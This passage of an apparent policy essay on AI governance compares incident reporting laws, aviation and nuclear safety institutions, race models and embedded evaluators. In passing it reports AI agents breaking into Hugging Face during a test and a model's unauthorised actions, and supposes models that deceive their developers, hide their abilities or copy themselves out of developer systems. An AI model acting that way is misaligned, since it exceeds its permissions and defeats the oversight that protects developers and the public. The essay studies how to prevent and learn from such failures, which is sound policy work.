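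The Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty, had a much weaker penalty. A country that emitted 100 tonnes over its limit had to cut an extra 130 tonnes in the next period, but it could demand a generous limit for that period before agreeing to take part.

Sabel's own account of China supports Barrett. Chinese officials were divided about joining the Montreal Protocol because the country had recently invested in factories to make the banned chemicals. The decisive argument was that China could not export refrigerators to rich countries unless it joined.

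The trade threat explains much of why countries joined, but not how they knew what to ask of each other afterwards. Barrett counts seven adjustments and amendments in the treaty's first 11 years. Expert advice also changed how the treaty was enforced. Countries had originally planned to ban trade in goods made using the chemicals but not containing them as well, until experts concluded that this was impracticable. Trade may have helped with the revisions too, since Lundberg, Szmurlo and Abman (2022), in *Strengthening International Environmental Agreements through Trade Policy*, find that trade liberalisation was associated with faster ratification of the amendments.

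Sabel and Victor accept that learning needs a threat behind it, and the trade ban worked much like one of their penalty defaults. The dispute is more about how far the example generalises. Battistoni points out in *We need political not technological innovation* that the main makers of the chemicals could earn more from the substitutes. Production of the old chemicals was worth about $2.2 billion a year in 1987, against $2.5 trillion in revenue for oil and gas in 2019. Oil companies, for which fossil fuels are the whole business, have fought regulation and the science behind it.

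As in the ozone case, only a few companies make frontier AI. But like oil companies, they have staked nearly everything on their product and have no safer, more profitable alternative. Experimentalist governance also requires the parties to agree that the problem exists and is urgent, but some governments and companies doubt that AI's most extreme risks are real or urgent.

### What developers must report

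An experimentalist system can't work without reports, and several governments now require them from AI developers.

| Law | What developers must report | To whom | How fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, whose duties for general-purpose models began in August 2025 | Serious incidents involving the most capable models | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | "Without undue delay"; a voluntary code of practice sets 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
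| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Critical safety incidents | The state's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| New York's RAISE Act, in force from January 2027 | Safety incidents | The state, which is creating an AI office in its financial regulator | 72 hours |

SB 53 is the clearest example of a law designed for learning. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) describes it as a way out of the evidence dilemma, because it should produce the evidence that later rules will need. According to the California Legislature's analysis, the bill sets no particular safety standards. Developers must explain whether and how they manage catastrophic risks, and large developers must also send the state summaries of the risks from their internal use of their models. The statute keeps those summaries confidential (Counsel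 Stack), so rivals and the public learn nothing from them directly.

State officials said California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act did not cover the Hugging Face break-in, the first big incident after the law took effect. When Governor Gavin Newsom signed the law, the Los Angeles Times' *Newsom signs AI transparency bill prioritizing safety* (2025) described it as covering cyberattacks and unsafe behaviour by autonomous AI. The legal definition of an incident is much narrower. The National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026) lists theft of a model or loss of control that leads to death or injury, harm from a catastrophic risk, and a model's use of deception to undermine its developer's controls. Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*,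 reports that Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the law, thinks it was a mistake not to cover the break-in.

OpenAI notified the EU. But GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief from September 2026, points out that the EU does not require an independent investigation or make developers routinely share lessons with each other. GovAI wants reporting duties to cover near misses and incidents during training, testing and internal use, and wants governments to specify which records developers must keep.

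In November, experts advising Newsom recommended shortening California's main deadline for reporting incidents from 15 days to 48 hours, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. That would have made little difference in 2026, because the clock starts only when a developer discovers an incident, and Anthropic took from January to August to find one of its intrusions. The law also doesn't define "discover", as Mondaq's *How GCs Can Get Ahead Of California's Transparency In Frontier Artificial Intelligence* notes. A duty to look for incidents would do more. OpenAI proposed something like this in August, when it asked the state to require developers to monitor for serious incidents while training and testing their models, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*.

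California has no official count of incident reports yet. The first annual report is due on 1 January 2027, according to the state's schedule. The state will combine the incidents and remove names, which protects companies but may also remove the technical details another developer would need to avoid the same failure.

Even a broad reporting duty will fail if hiding an incident is cheaper than reporting it. SB 53's maximum penalty is $1 million per violation. Suppose California extended the duty to near misses at the same penalty. If reporting a near miss would cost a developer $20 million in lawsuits and lost sales, and officials would uncover one hidden near miss in ten, hiding one would cost only $100,000 on average. The state would have to raise the fine to $200 million to make hiding cost as much as reporting. GovAI suggests reducing the cost of reporting instead, by testing "safe harbour"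 arrangements that protect developers who report early, a method aviation has used for half a century.

### Why pilots report their own mistakes

On 1 December 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Washington descended too early and hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misread the same approach in the same way and narrowly missed the mountain. They told their company, which warned its own pilots, but the warning never reached TWA.

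The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, responded in 1975 by inviting pilots to report such mistakes. Many did not trust an agency that could take away their licences. In 1976 the space agency NASA, which has no power over pilots, began to run the Aviation Safety Reporting System on the FAA's behalf. It has since received more than two million reports. Three features make it safe to use:

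- NASA's analysts remove the names before anyone else sees a report.
- The FAA does not use the reports to punish the people who file them.
- A pilot who reports an unintentional violation within ten days can usually avoid a fine or suspension even if the FAA learns of it in another way. Crimes and accidents don't qualify.

Pilots also have a personal reason to report, because they fly the same routes as everyone else and would like others to warn them too.

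Anonymous reporting of AI failures would be easier to arrange for employees than for companies. An engineer can stay anonymous among thousands of colleagues, but there are so few frontier developers that rivals could often guess which company had filed a report. California's SB 53 already protects some employees who raise concerns, and Governor Newsom's expert advisers want to extend that protection to contractors and former employees.

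NASA has no authority over airlines, so the reports improve safety only if the FAA or the industry acts on them. Sometimes they don't act fast enough even on clear evidence. After a Boeing 737 MAX crashed in October 2018, FAA analysts estimated that the design could cause about 15 more fatal crashes over the fleet's lifetime if nobody fixed it. The FAA let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on a repair, and a second crash killed 157 people the following March.

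### Why nuclear operators fix their plants

The American nuclear industry also set up its main institution for learning about risks after ignoring a warning. In September 1977, a valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and operators wrongly cut back the emergency cooling water. The reactor was running at low power, so no serious harm followed. An engineer at the firm that designed the reactor urged the company to warn other plants, but it didn't. Eighteen months later, the same kind of valve stuck open at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. Operators made the same mistake, and part of the reactor core melted.

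Within a year of the Three Mile Island accident, the companies that ran nuclear plants founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). Its teams, which include staff from other companies' plants, inspect and grade each site roughly every two years. The results stay confidential, so plant staff can be frank with inspectors who do the same job elsewhere.

INPO also gets operators to act on what it finds. Chief executives learn each other's grades at an annual meeting, and a poor grade is embarrassing. The industry's mutual insurer charges more to insure plants with poor grades. The political scientist Joseph Rees called his 1994 study of INPO *Hostages of Each Other* because the companies believed that another serious accident anywhere could turn the public against all of them.

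Rees also found that peer pressure had limits. INPO had criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years with little effect. The federal Nuclear Regulatory Commission shut the plant down in March 1987 after learning that control-room operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO's president then told the owner's board that its management was to blame, and the company's top executives soon left. The regulator's power to close the plant gave INPO's criticism much more force.

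AI developers also depend on each other's safety, since one company's disaster could bring strict rules for all. But the nuclear companies mostly had regional monopolies when they founded INPO, so they could help another plant without losing customers, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic compete for the same customers. A body like INPO would probably find it easier to get AI developers to share accounts of failures than details of how they build their models.

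Plant owners also can't choose a more lenient inspector than INPO, but AI developers usually choose their own evaluators. Rif Saurous of METR told a California Senate hearing that evaluators face "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the labs. CalMatters reports that Newsom's experts recommend licensing evaluators and suggest that the state consider assigning them to companies. The White House Accord still lets each company hire its own auditor.

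### Government institutes and scientific panels

Governments can also produce evidence themselves. Britain's AI Security Institute, founded in 2023, employs its own researchers to test models, and their testing uncovered Mythos 5's unauthorised actions in August. Its American equivalent, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, is part of the Commerce Department. Both rely mainly on developers' voluntary cooperation. The EU's AI Office has more power because the AI Act lets it demand information and evaluate general-purpose models.

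International panels review existing research rather than test models. The *International AI Safety Report* summarizes this research for a group of governments. In August 2025 the United Nations General Assembly created a second body, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. Its 40 members do not represent their countries, and they are to publish a yearly summary that informs policy without recommending any. The panel's mandate excludes military uses. The General Assembly appointed the members in February 2026 over the objection of the United States, where most of the leading developers are based.

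The best-known panel of this kind, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, asks governments to approve the summaries of its reports line by line. This makes it hard for governments to reject the findings later, but a full assessment takes six or seven years. A yearly AI report is much quicker, but developers now release several generations of models in a year. Such panels are therefore better at settling questions that stay relevant across generations, such as whether a type of test predicts real behaviour, than at judging the newest model.

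### When experts change what governments want

Experts can influence what governments want, as well as supplying them with facts. The political scientist Peter Haas argued in 1992 that governments facing a complex new problem often don't know what their interests are, so they turn to people who seem to understand the problem. He used the term "epistemic community" for a network of recognised experts who share values, beliefs about what causes the problem, standards of evidence and a sense of what policy should achieve. If members of such a network advise several governments, those governments may begin to want similar things even if their economic or military positions haven't changed.

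Haas's best-known case is the cleanup of the Mediterranean. Algeria at first opposed strict pollution controls as a threat to its industry, but came to support them after marine scientists gained influence in its government. The chemical maker DuPont made a similar reversal in the ozone case. In early March 1988 it still told US senators that the evidence didn't justify drastic cuts in ozone-depleting chemicals. Later that month a large scientific panel reported that the ozone layer was already thinning, and within two weeks DuPont announced that it would stop making the chemicals. It also expected to sell the substitutes, so the science alone may not have been enough.

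Haas's idea offers hope that two rivals in AI could both come to see a race as a bad gamble without first trusting each other. But it depends on experts agreeing about causes, and the views of the specialists and forecasters who debated AI risk in 2023 barely converged. When experts disagree, governments can choose the ones who suit them. In Inquirer's *AI’s greatest risk* (2025), an associate professor at Tsinghua University in Beijing argues that governments already do this and now compete to define the risk itself. On this account, American talk of danger from frontier models makes Silicon Valley essential to any solution, Europe's emphasis on ethics extends its experience in regulating data, and China's talk of AI safety as a global public good challenges Western dominance. The professor recommends letting different systems of governance compete and prove themselves in practice.

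Competing regulatory systems could teach governments a lot about harms that stay inside one country. They are less suitable for dangers that cross borders, because other countries would share the damage from a failed experiment. Agreement on narrow questions may be more realistic than a single theory of AI risk or competition among several. American and Chinese specialists who disagree about the risk of human extinction from AI could still agree on whether a particular model can break into a power company's computer network, since each side could run the test.

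### Rules that someone has to revise

Lawmakers can allow for what they don't yet know by including a procedure for revision in a law. The EU AI Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, and lets the European Commission change that threshold without a new act of parliament. California's SB 53 lets the state's Department of Technology advise on which developers the law should cover, but the Legislature has to make any changes.

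California's response to the 2026 incidents shows how long that can take. The break-in at Hugging Face happened in July. In September, Newsom ordered state agencies to recommend changes, including wider reporting of incidents in which developers lose control of their models, as CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) explains. The recommendations came out on 18 November, and legislators can introduce bills from 7 December. A bill passed in the ordinary 2027 session would normally take effect in January 2028, nearly 18 months after the break-in. A special session, which Newsom has suggested, could be faster.

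This is quick for lawmaking, and California has followed much of the experimentalist cycle. It set a modest rule, saw that the rule missed an important case, and asked experts how to fix it. But the evidence came from Hugging Face and the developers rather than from the reporting system. And if a dangerous ability doubled every four months, it would grow more than 22-fold in those 18 months. A regulator with authority to change the list of reportable incidents could have closed this gap within weeks.

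### Agreeing on the response in advance

Even if rules were made faster, companies and governments would still need to know how to respond to a disaster. Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, argues that developers' policies focus on preventing failures and include little about how companies, infrastructure operators and governments would respond together when prevention fails. Even very reliable prevention leaves a substantial risk across an industry. If ten developers each had a 99% chance of getting through a year without a serious failure, the chance that at least one would fail within five years would be about 40%.

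Mengesha's diagnosis includes both a coordination failure and a learning failure. Preparing for emergencies is a public good, but each company that prepares pays for its own plans and gives up some freedom to improvise. Too little preparation happens as a result, so in a crisis the main parties would be discussing their responses for the first time. Without shared procedures for responding, they also can't learn from failures quickly enough.

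Other dangerous fields have solved parts of this problem. The International Health Regulations make governments report possible health emergencies within a fixed time, and nuclear regulators grade accidents on a common scale, so that nobody has to argue about words during an emergency. Mengesha proposes a Scenario Response Registry to do similar work for AI:

1. An independent panel writes a set of scenarios, such as a model that copies itself out of a developer's systems but can't improve itself.
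2. Developers, cloud companies, infrastructure operators and government agencies each file a plan that states what would make them act, what they would do and what resources they have set aside.
3. A public authority compares the plans for gaps, duplication and conflicts. It can restrict who sees the details.
4. Drills and real incidents show what needs to change in the scenarios and plans.

To discourage empty promises, companies could post bonds that they would lose if they failed to act when their own trigger was met. Companies with good plans could receive lighter regulation or access to public computing power.

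A registry might have helped in the Hugging Face case. If every developer had already filed a plan to search its own records after any unexplained AI attack, OpenAI might have recognised its agents before 20 July, and Anthropic could have found its intrusions without waiting for OpenAI's announcement.

A registry would help most in a Stag Hunt. It would do much less against a company that gains by doing nothing, unless the bond were large. Mengesha also warns that the panel could choose the wrong scenarios, that companies could file plans they can't carry out, and that a neat set of plans could create false confidence. However, a first version needs only a few scenarios, some willing participants, a body to review the plans and regular exercises. It could start in one country or with a small group of companies, and Mengesha thinks starting with an imperfect registry would be better than waiting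 for a perfect one.

### When the first failure can't be undone

In aviation, nuclear power and ozone protection, people learned from failures and could still repair the damage or at least prevent the next failure. Governments could begin by halving the use of ozone-depleting chemicals because the ozone layer thins slowly and can recover. The Three Mile Island accident destroyed a reactor but released little radiation. Mengesha points out that advanced AI may cause greater harm and leave less time to respond, which would make learning by doing undesirable or even impossible.

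Near misses are the main way around this, and a simple model shows how much they can help. Suppose, with invented numbers, that there are on average 100 near misses for every catastrophe, that they occur at random, and that regulators need to study ten to understand and fix the problem.

- If developers report every near miss, the chance that regulators will see ten before the first catastrophe is (100/101)¹⁰, or about 91%.
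- If developers report one in ten, it falls to (10/11)¹⁰, or about 39%.
- If only three near misses happen for every catastrophe, it is just (3/4)¹⁰, or about 6%, even with perfect reporting.

Better reporting is very valuable when a danger gives plenty of warning, but it can't make up for a danger that gives hardly any. The hardest case would be an AI that hid its abilities until no one could stop it, because people would not recognize the near misses.

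For a danger like that, experimentalists can still use a penalty default, with the strict rule in place from the start. Regulators would prohibit the irreversible step until developers showed they could take it safely, and would relax the rule as evidence came in. California may move in this direction. Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026) reports that Newsom's recommendations include a power to cap recursive self-improvement.

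Such a rule gives developers a strong reason to produce evidence, but it also makes them wait, which does little good if a rival elsewhere takes the step first. California can regulate OpenAI and Anthropic, which are based in San Francisco, but not a laboratory in Beijing.

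## Which safety measures address which failure

Most AI safety measures are smaller than a treaty or a new regulator, and many do some of what both would do. The agreement test and the information test can help sort them. A measure helps with a coordination failure if, like a binding agreement, it changes what each side gains from racing or gives each side reason to trust the others. It helps with a learning failure if it brings the parties closer to an accurate shared estimate of the risk.

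### Alignment and interpretability research

Alignment researchers try to make AI systems do what their developers intend, and interpretability researchers try to work out what is happening inside them. Both fields produce evidence about risk. They can also reduce how much performance a developer gives up to get a safe model, but the developer may respond by speeding up development.

Modeling Cooperation's *Announcing the SPT Model web app for AI governance* explains how Robert Trager and four colleagues model this choice as a trade-off between safety and performance. Each level of safety limits how capable a system a developer can build. A safety breakthrough lets the developer get the same performance with less risk, or more performance with the same risk. People often respond to safer equipment by taking more risk, which economists call risk compensation. With seat belts and bicycle helmets,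 this usually cancels only part of the safety benefit, but competition between AI developers can cancel all the benefit of a safety breakthrough.

The following example uses invented numbers.

1. Two firms each choose a level of performance. A firm's chance of winning the market is its share of their combined performance, so equal firms have an even chance.
2. Each point of performance adds a chance *c* that the winner's AI causes a disaster. At first, *c* is 1 in 30.
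3. A firm gains only if it wins and its AI is safe.
4. With today's methods, nobody can build a system above 30 points.

A firm with performance *x*, facing a rival with performance *y*, therefore tries to maximize *x*/(*x* + *y*) × (1 − *cx*). When both firms do this, each settles at a performance of 1/(3*c*) or 30 points, whichever is lower.

| Danger per point | Performance each firm chooses | Chance of disaster | Chance of disaster if both agree to stay at 10 points |
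|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 30 | 10 | 33% | 33% |
| 1 in 60 | 20 | 33% | 17% |
| 1 in 120 | 30 | 25% | 8% |
| 1 in 240 | 30 | 12.5% | 4% |

The first breakthrough halves the danger per point but does not lower the overall risk. If both firms stayed at 10 points, each would have a 42% chance of winning safely. But either could raise its chance to 45% by moving alone to about 16 points, so both speed up, and each ends up with a 33% chance. Research starts to lower this risk only when the firms reach the limit of what they can build.

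Modeling Cooperation concludes that small safety advances help most when developers care little about safety, because these developers are already building the most capable systems they can. Somewhat careful developers can still speed up, which reduces the benefit. The model leaves out the possibility that safety research also raises the limit on performance, which would cancel some of the benefit that remains.

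*Notes on risk compensation* shows that the effect can occur without a rival. Nobody would have bought a ticket on an aeroplane as unreliable as the Wright brothers' prototypes, so the first safety improvements probably led to more crashes by making people willing to fly. Later improvements made crashes far rarer. Training chatbots on human feedback may have had a similar effect. It made the models more reliable, which may have made some companies comfortable releasing more capable ones. The essay leaves open how large the effect is for AI, and the example above shows only that it could be large. The effect is a reason to combine safety research with limits on performance, not to do less research.

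### Capability evaluations

Capability evaluations measure what a model can do, such as whether it can break into a computer network or carry out AI research. They address a learning failure if the tests keep up with the models. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) notes that many earlier evaluations treated models like chatbots. Such tests are poor at measuring what an agent can do when it works alone for hours.

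Evaluators can publish a warning, but they usually can't act on it. METR, for example, has reviewed what Anthropic's risk reports say about automated AI research, but it has no power to delay a training run. In May, METR (2026) found that the February report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because a staff survey provided little evidence about the overall risk. In November, METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risks from the company's July models were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Ajeya Cotra of METR went further, writing in a comment quoted by thezvi that Anthropic appeared to have crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its safety policy.

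Some people inside companies do have that power. Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition critical of OpenAI's restructuring, reports testimony that the company's safety committee had twice formally asked for a model to be delayed, and that its requests for more data had held up others. The committee met no resistance, though the public doesn't know which models it delayed or why. But it can delay only OpenAI's models. If the company's rivals carry on, the coordination failure remains even though the evidence has reached someone with authority.

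### Frontier safety policies

Frontier safety policies address one kind of learning failure, in which a company has a worrying result but nobody is responsible for acting on it. According to Mengesha, these policies set clear triggers, name decision-makers and firmly commit companies to holding back models that lack the required safeguards.

Companies' safety policies work less well against a coordination failure. Companies can rewrite them, as Anthropic did in February 2026. Anthropic's and OpenAI's 2025 policies also let each company relax its safeguards if a rival passed a danger threshold without similar ones. Mengesha thinks the industry needs conditional, public rules, but objects that Anthropic's clause only loosens a commitment.

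Such a clause might even deter a rival. In the two-firm Prisoner's Dilemma, a firm gains $20 million if it releases alone but loses $60 million if the other firm releases too, so it has less reason to go first if it expects the other to follow quickly. But the threat works only if the rival values the other company's caution. The least careful developer may not, and it could still trigger the clause. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) gave failing grades to three companies, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral. When a developer carries out the threat, the public bears much of the extra risk. A clause could instead promise stronger safeguards once named rivals adopt them, which would offer assurance without exposing the public to that risk.

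Companies can also easily write policies for appearances. In his review of Amodei's November essay, thezvi notes that Anthropic wrote one framework to satisfy California's law and keeps another as its real policy. He says he doesn't know how lawmakers could specify a risk report that xAI, Meta, Anthropic, OpenAI or Google couldn't easily game if they wanted to.

### Liability and insurance

Liability makes a company pay for harm it causes to others, so it can correct an externality without an agreement between rivals. In the fear version of the two-firm case, each untested release costs the other firm $80 million on average. If the releasing firm had to pay that as well as its own $80 million, it would spend $160 million to earn $100 million, so it would wait regardless of what its rival did. In practice, courts rarely compensate a company for sales it lost because customers turned against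 a whole industry. Liability mostly protects people who suffer more direct harm.

A company can't excuse carelessness by showing that its rivals are just as careless. In the *T.J. Hooper* case of 1932, an American court held a tugboat company responsible for barges lost in a storm because its tugs had no working radios to receive weather warnings, even though most tug owners didn't supply radios either. Amodei wants AI companies to remain liable when they fail to take reasonable care, even if they have obeyed an AI law.

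A company that expects to pay for accidents has a reason to find out how likely they are. However, its lawyers may discourage staff from writing down what they find, because a plaintiff could use the record to prove fault.

Liability's incentive fails when the harm is more than the company is worth, because the company can't lose more than that. Amodei argues that liability alone can't ensure safety, and thezvi agrees.

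Compulsory insurance turns an estimate of risk into a price. If a developer had to insure against $20 billion of damage, a 1% annual risk would cost at least $200 million a year in premiums. A developer that could prove the risk was only 0.5% would save $100 million, which would pay for a lot of testing. But insurers have few past AI accidents to learn from, and a single fault could bring claims against many customers at once. Insurers would also limit their cover. American nuclear operators must buy private insurance and contribute to a shared pool after an accident at any plant. Federal law caps their total liability, so the public could still face the largest losses.

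### Staged release

In a staged release, a developer gives a model to a small group first and widens access as evidence comes in. OpenAI released GPT-2, an early language model, in four stages over nine months in 2019.

Suppose a fault causes serious harm once in every 10,000 uses. A trial of 30,000 uses has a 95% chance of revealing it and would cause about three harmful incidents. An immediate release followed by 100 million uses would cause about 10,000 incidents. But if the fault appears only once in 100 million uses, the trial has a 0.03% chance of revealing it.

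Staged release helps developers learn about common harms, but it can't reveal dangers that arise before the first stage, during testing or internal use. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test, and the Indian Express reports that unreleased models account for much of the recent acceleration in Anthropic's research. A slow release also gives rivals time to take customers, so developers might need an agreement before they all accept long trials.

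### Export controls

American restrictions on selling advanced chips to China produce no evidence about how dangerous AI is, and they don't require either side to hold back. Their supporters hope that a larger lead will give American developers time to be careful. In the 2013 race model, a larger lead can make the leader more careful. When two rivals know each other's capabilities, the leader's safety level is the capability gap divided by their enmity, up to a maximum of 1.

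- With a gap of 0.2 and enmity of 0.4, the safety level is 0.5 and the chance of disaster is 50%.
- If controls widen the gap to 0.3, the chance of disaster falls to 25%.
- If they also double the enmity to 0.8, it rises to 62.5%.

Controls reduce the risk in this model only if they increase the gap by a larger proportion than they increase the enmity. They might, since a chip shortage directly affects a laggard's progress and nobody can measure enmity. But in the contest experiments that *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* reviews, people often took greater risks when they were unlikely to win. A laggard with little hope of winning might do the same.

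Another argument for chip controls is that they favour the more careful side, but a small difference in caution may not be enough to justify them. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023), by Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, finds that subsidising a safety-conscious developer doesn't reliably make a race safer unless that developer is much more safety-conscious than its competitors. Restricting chips resembles subsidising everyone the restriction doesn't cover, so the finding may apply to chip controls too.

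Amodei wants the United States to negotiate with China on safety while keeping the controls. These aims conflict unless Washington is willing to ease the controls somewhat in return for inspections.

### Embedded evaluators

Giving outside evaluators continuing access to an AI company, similar to an employee's, could address both failures. Amodei promised this for Anthropic in September. The evaluators would report incidents, check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, and examine both its finished models and how it trains them. Amodei called this the key step for verifying any promise about pace, and compared it to regulators placing supervisors inside banks. Sam Altman made a similar pledge for OpenAI on 12 September.

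Anthropic has gone further in carrying this out. Its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a METR team had started work. According to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, six METR employees have company computers, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors. They can't see customer data, legally privileged documents or the design of the models. Anthropic can't veto their findings but can require narrow redactions, which METR may dispute in public without revealing the redacted material. Other evaluators have less freedom. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit that is reviewing one chapter of a risk report, needs Anthropic's approval to publish.

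On 16 November, OpenAI announced pilot projects with four organisations. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes their tasks, and thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* sets out many of the terms.

| Evaluator at OpenAI | What it will examine | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would notice | Six people for four months; OpenAI chooses which staff they can speak to |
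| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, which trains models through rewards | One training run, a narrower scope than METR had proposed |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks; no publication of results about models that only OpenAI uses |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, though it will publish some findings |

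NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the programme as much more restrictive than the access Altman had promised. thezvi welcomes the projects but points out that none checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices. The projects may therefore produce good evidence about OpenAI's models without giving its rivals much assurance about its conduct.

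The two-firm Stag Hunt shows why a visit should do both. Suppose both firms believe an untested model has a 1% chance of failing badly, when the true chance is 20%. Each also thinks there is a 40% chance that its rival will wait. Evaluators then visit both firms, and they catch 60% of secret preparations for a release.

- If they report only the true risk, each firm would now wait if it were more than 50% confident in its rival. It is only 40% confident, so both release.
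- If they report only that they found no secret preparations, each firm's confidence rises to 62.5%. Both still think the risk is tiny, so both release.
- If they report both findings, both firms wait.

With Prisoner's Dilemma payoffs, the firms would also need a penalty, which evaluators have no power to impose.

Secrecy hinders research on risk more than it hinders checks on whether companies keep their agreements. METR could freely share the main conclusions of its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a separate project from the embedded programme, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Other researchers can't check an argument about risk without its evidence. An evaluator can answer the simpler question of whether a company has stayed within an agreed limit without explaining how the company trains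 its models.

Rivals still have to trust the evaluators. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) points out that Anthropic and OpenAI choose their own evaluators, and that in many cases OpenAI also approves individual team members. (The magazine's parent organisation has sued OpenAI.) Anthropic is paying one of its evaluators, the consultancy Accenture, with which it already runs a joint business group. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* contrasts this with an open letter in which a group of evaluators said they should have no other significant business with the companies they assess. METR accepts no payment for its risk assessments, according to its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, but it depends on the companies for continued access.

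Letting evaluators describe the restrictions on their work offers some protection. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says OpenAI has agreed that the team can publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work. OpenAI can't demand a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently, but Apollo can say when OpenAI refuses to confirm something, so readers can at least see where evidence is missing.

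Foreign governments would be harder to convince. If Beijing thought that American evaluators would report only one secret breach in ten, a clean report would raise its confidence that no breach had occurred from 40% to just 43%. During the Cold War, each side addressed this problem by sending its own inspectors. Under a 1987 treaty on nuclear missiles, American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk, and Soviet inspectors lived beside a plant in Utah. They mainly checked what left the factories, whereas an AI evaluator has to examine secrets inside the facility. Neither Washington nor Beijing is likely to allow that soon, though each might accept a neutral team with a much narrower task.

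### Two errors of diagnosis

The first error is to enforce a limit that people see no point in. In 1974, during an oil shortage, the US Congress got every state to adopt a speed limit of 55 miles per hour by threatening to withhold money for roads. Researchers credited the limit with saving thousands of lives a year, but many drivers ignored it once fuel was plentiful, and Montana fined them just $5. Congress relaxed the limit in 1987 and repealed it in 1995 because the people who had to obey and enforce it no longer saw the point. A developer that thinks a limit on training is pointless would have much more money than a driver to spend on getting around it.

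Collecting more evidence of danger does little good when nobody is free to act on it. Suppose evaluators inside three developers each discover that the next generation of models is dangerous. Each company reads its own confidential report, but it fears that stopping would hand the market to the other two, and its lawyers warn that a joint pause could break antitrust law, so all three continue. Another report would help only if it persuaded lawmakers to change the rules.

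A study's sponsors can catch this error early by asking each party, before paying for the study, what it would do after each possible result. If no party's answer depends on the result, the parties need a different agreement, law or penalty before they need the study. A similar check for the first error is to ask the people who would enforce a limit whether they would still enforce it when that became expensive.

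### Which measures should come first

Amodei's three-step plan begins with embedded evaluators, though he says the steps need not follow strictly in order. There is a good case for starting with evaluators, because one company can admit them without waiting for others and they are useful whichever diagnosis turns out to be right. Courts can already apply liability, so it also belongs near the start.

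Governments should start building enforcement tools before the evidence is conclusive, because the tools take a long time to build. If a system for checking chips takes 24 months to develop and a warning is likely to arrive 12 months before the danger, governments have to begin a year before the warning. If the danger never appears, they will have wasted some money. They can postpone choosing the actual limit, since that decision does need evidence.

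Limits should come before the safety breakthroughs that would tempt developers to speed up. In the performance example, the first breakthrough halved the risk if the firms had agreed to stay at 10 points, but didn't reduce it otherwise. *Against racing to AGI* adds that racing leads to fewer safety breakthroughs. If competition doubles the speed of progress, researchers have half as long to use each generation of AI systems for safety work before the next one replaces it. Competition also moves people and computing power from safety to capabilities.

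Export controls are the hardest measures to match to a particular failure. A government that tightens them during negotiations may gain leverage or lose the other side's trust, and neither the race models nor the experiments show which is more likely.

The table sorts these measures together with the institutions that governments and companies have tried or proposed.

| Measure | Effect on a coordination failure | Effect on a learning failure | What it leaves untouched |
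|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment and interpretability research | Makes restraint cheaper, but may reward speed | Produces evidence about how models behave and why | The pressure to turn safety gains into performance |
| Capability evaluations | Little by themselves | Show what models can do | The power to delay a model |
| Frontier safety policies | Weak, especially if a rival's conduct can relax them | Connect test results to decisions | Developers that have no policy or rewrite it |
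| Liability | Makes racers pay for some of the harm | Rewards private research into risk | Harm larger than a company's assets |
| Compulsory insurance | Charges riskier developers more | Makes insurers estimate the risk | Losses above the limit of the cover |
| Staged release | None without an agreement | Reveals common harms at low cost | Rare harms and internal use |
| Export controls | May widen a lead, but may also increase hostility | None | Dangers from the leader's own AI |
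| Embedded evaluators | Assure rivals that a company is keeping its promises | Produce evidence from training and internal use | Penalties, and distrust abroad |
| Treaties | Bind rival states | Little, unless they require shared research | How to choose the right limit |
| Chip tracking and other verification | Makes promises easier to check | Shows who could train large models | How dangerous a permitted model is |
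| National licensing and limits on pace | Bind every developer in the country | Can require tests before release | Developers abroad |
| Antitrust guidance or waivers | Make it safer for companies to discuss restraint | Make it safer to share findings | The temptation to break a promise |
| White House Accord | Offers some assurance about safety practices | Requires internal checks and outside audits | The speed of development |
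| US–China dialogue and hotline | Reduce the chance of a dangerous misunderstanding | Pass on news of incidents | Any limit on development |
| Mandatory incident reporting | Little by itself | Shares evidence of failures | Incidents that nobody discovers |
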